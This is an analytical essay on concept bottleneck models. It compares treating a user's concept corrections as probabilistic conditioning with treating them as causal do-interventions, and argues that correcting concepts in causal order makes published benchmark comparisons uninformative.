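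Their objection is stronger when the data change. Suppose a model learned from a population in which 30% of people smoke, and doctors now use it where only 10% do. Smoking still causes bronchitis with a probability of 0.6, so an update from smoking to bronchitis remains correct. But the reverse update also depends on how common smoking is. Among people with bronchitis, the share of smokers is now 0.06/0.24 = 0.25, but a model that conditions with the old numbers would raise its estimate that a person with bronchitis smokes from 0.30 to 0.56. Leaving the estimate at 0.30 would be more accurate.

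An update to causes depends on more facts about the population than an update to effects, but in this example the smoking rate would have to fall by a third, to about 20%, before ignoring the evidence gave a better estimate than the old conditional one. If smoking became more common, conditioning would always remain the better choice.

In the coloured-digit test, C2BM gained the most from a corrected number because its graph has no arrow between colour and parity. That gain has little to do with how corrections spread between concepts, so the test supports De Felice and colleagues less than it seems to. A standard CBM with its weight on colour set to zero would have the same advantage.

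In this test, spreading the correction by correlation could have helped. Every 3 in the training images was green, but the 3s in the test images are red or blue. If a user corrects the number to 3, conditioning wrongly moves the colour estimate towards green. That error would make a task predictor that has learned "green means odd" more likely to give the right answer. If a user instead corrects the colour of a red 3, conditioning would make the correct number less likely, because red digits were always even in training. In the experiment, correcting the colour made no difference in any model, presumably because the encoders had already recognised it.

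The other tests don't settle the dispute either, because they change the images, while the objection to conditioning concerns changes in how concepts occur together. The encoder fails on the altered MNISTAdd images, but the relationship between the two digits stays the same. Even the coloured version breaks no correlation between concepts, because colour isn't one of them.

### What correcting from the top downwards hides

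Both causal papers correct concepts in order of depth in the graph, causes before effects. De Felice and colleagues call this the only policy aligned with real cause and effect. Chen and Zhao adopt it because a concept near the top can influence more of the others. They add that this order may not be the best, since correcting a direct cause that almost determines the label could help more.

The order also makes conditioning and a do-intervention give the same estimates. Suppose the user has corrected a set of concepts that includes every parent of each of its members, and there are no hidden common causes. Each corrected concept's factor in the joint distribution is then a fixed number, because the values of the concept and its parents are known. Conditioning cancels these numbers when it rescales the product, and a do-intervention deletes them, so the same factors remain in both cases.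 If the concepts produce the image, it adds one more factor, which neither operation changes.

The smoking example shows how much the order matters:

| Order of corrections | After the first: conditioning | After the first: do | After the second: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker, then bronchitis | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Bronchitis, then smoker | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

The values are probabilities of shortness of breath after both concepts are corrected to 1. Someone who tested only the first order would conclude that the two rules are equivalent.

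MNISTAdd has two concepts, and corrections follow the causal order, starting with the first digit. After both corrections, the label is the sum of the two digits, so only the result after one correction is informative. That correction is to a concept with no parents, so the two rules must give the same result.

Conditioning and the do-rule would give very different results if the user corrected the second digit first. Each second digit is equally common overall, so when she corrects it to 4, the first digit is a 3 in 80% of cases, and a model that conditions on the correction could use this. Under do(second digit = 4), the graph leaves all ten values of the first digit equally likely, so CNPC has only the encoder's prediction to choose between them. The encoder got fewer than 20% of the digits right in the upside-down images. On those images, conditioning would give the right sum about 80%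 of the time, and the do-rule would give it no more often than the encoder predicts the first digit correctly.

Chen and Zhao motivate their model by saying that knowing a patient smokes should make lung cancer more likely. Their do-rule doesn't cover the reverse inference, from lung cancer to smoking. This gap would count as a failure of the do-rule, because the recorded label is the right answer after a correction.

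The published results therefore can't show that a causal model handles corrections better by treating them as do-interventions. If C2BM and CNPC outperform an SCBM when concepts are corrected in causal order, the advantage must have another source, such as a graph that represents the dependencies better than a normal distribution does. Both comparisons also used the SCBM with a single covariance matrix. On CelebA, where hidden common causes are likely, the two rules might differ even when corrections follow causal order, but no experiment on that dataset isolates the difference.

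Outside these experiments, people often learn about effects before causes. A doctor sees the cough and the X-ray before she knows the disease. A fair test would have users correct effects before causes, and would compare two versions of CNPC that differ only in whether the circuit conditions on the correction or applies a do-intervention. Repeating the test with a changed smoking rate, for example, would show how far the data can shift before De Felice and colleagues' objection outweighs the benefit of using the correction as evidence.
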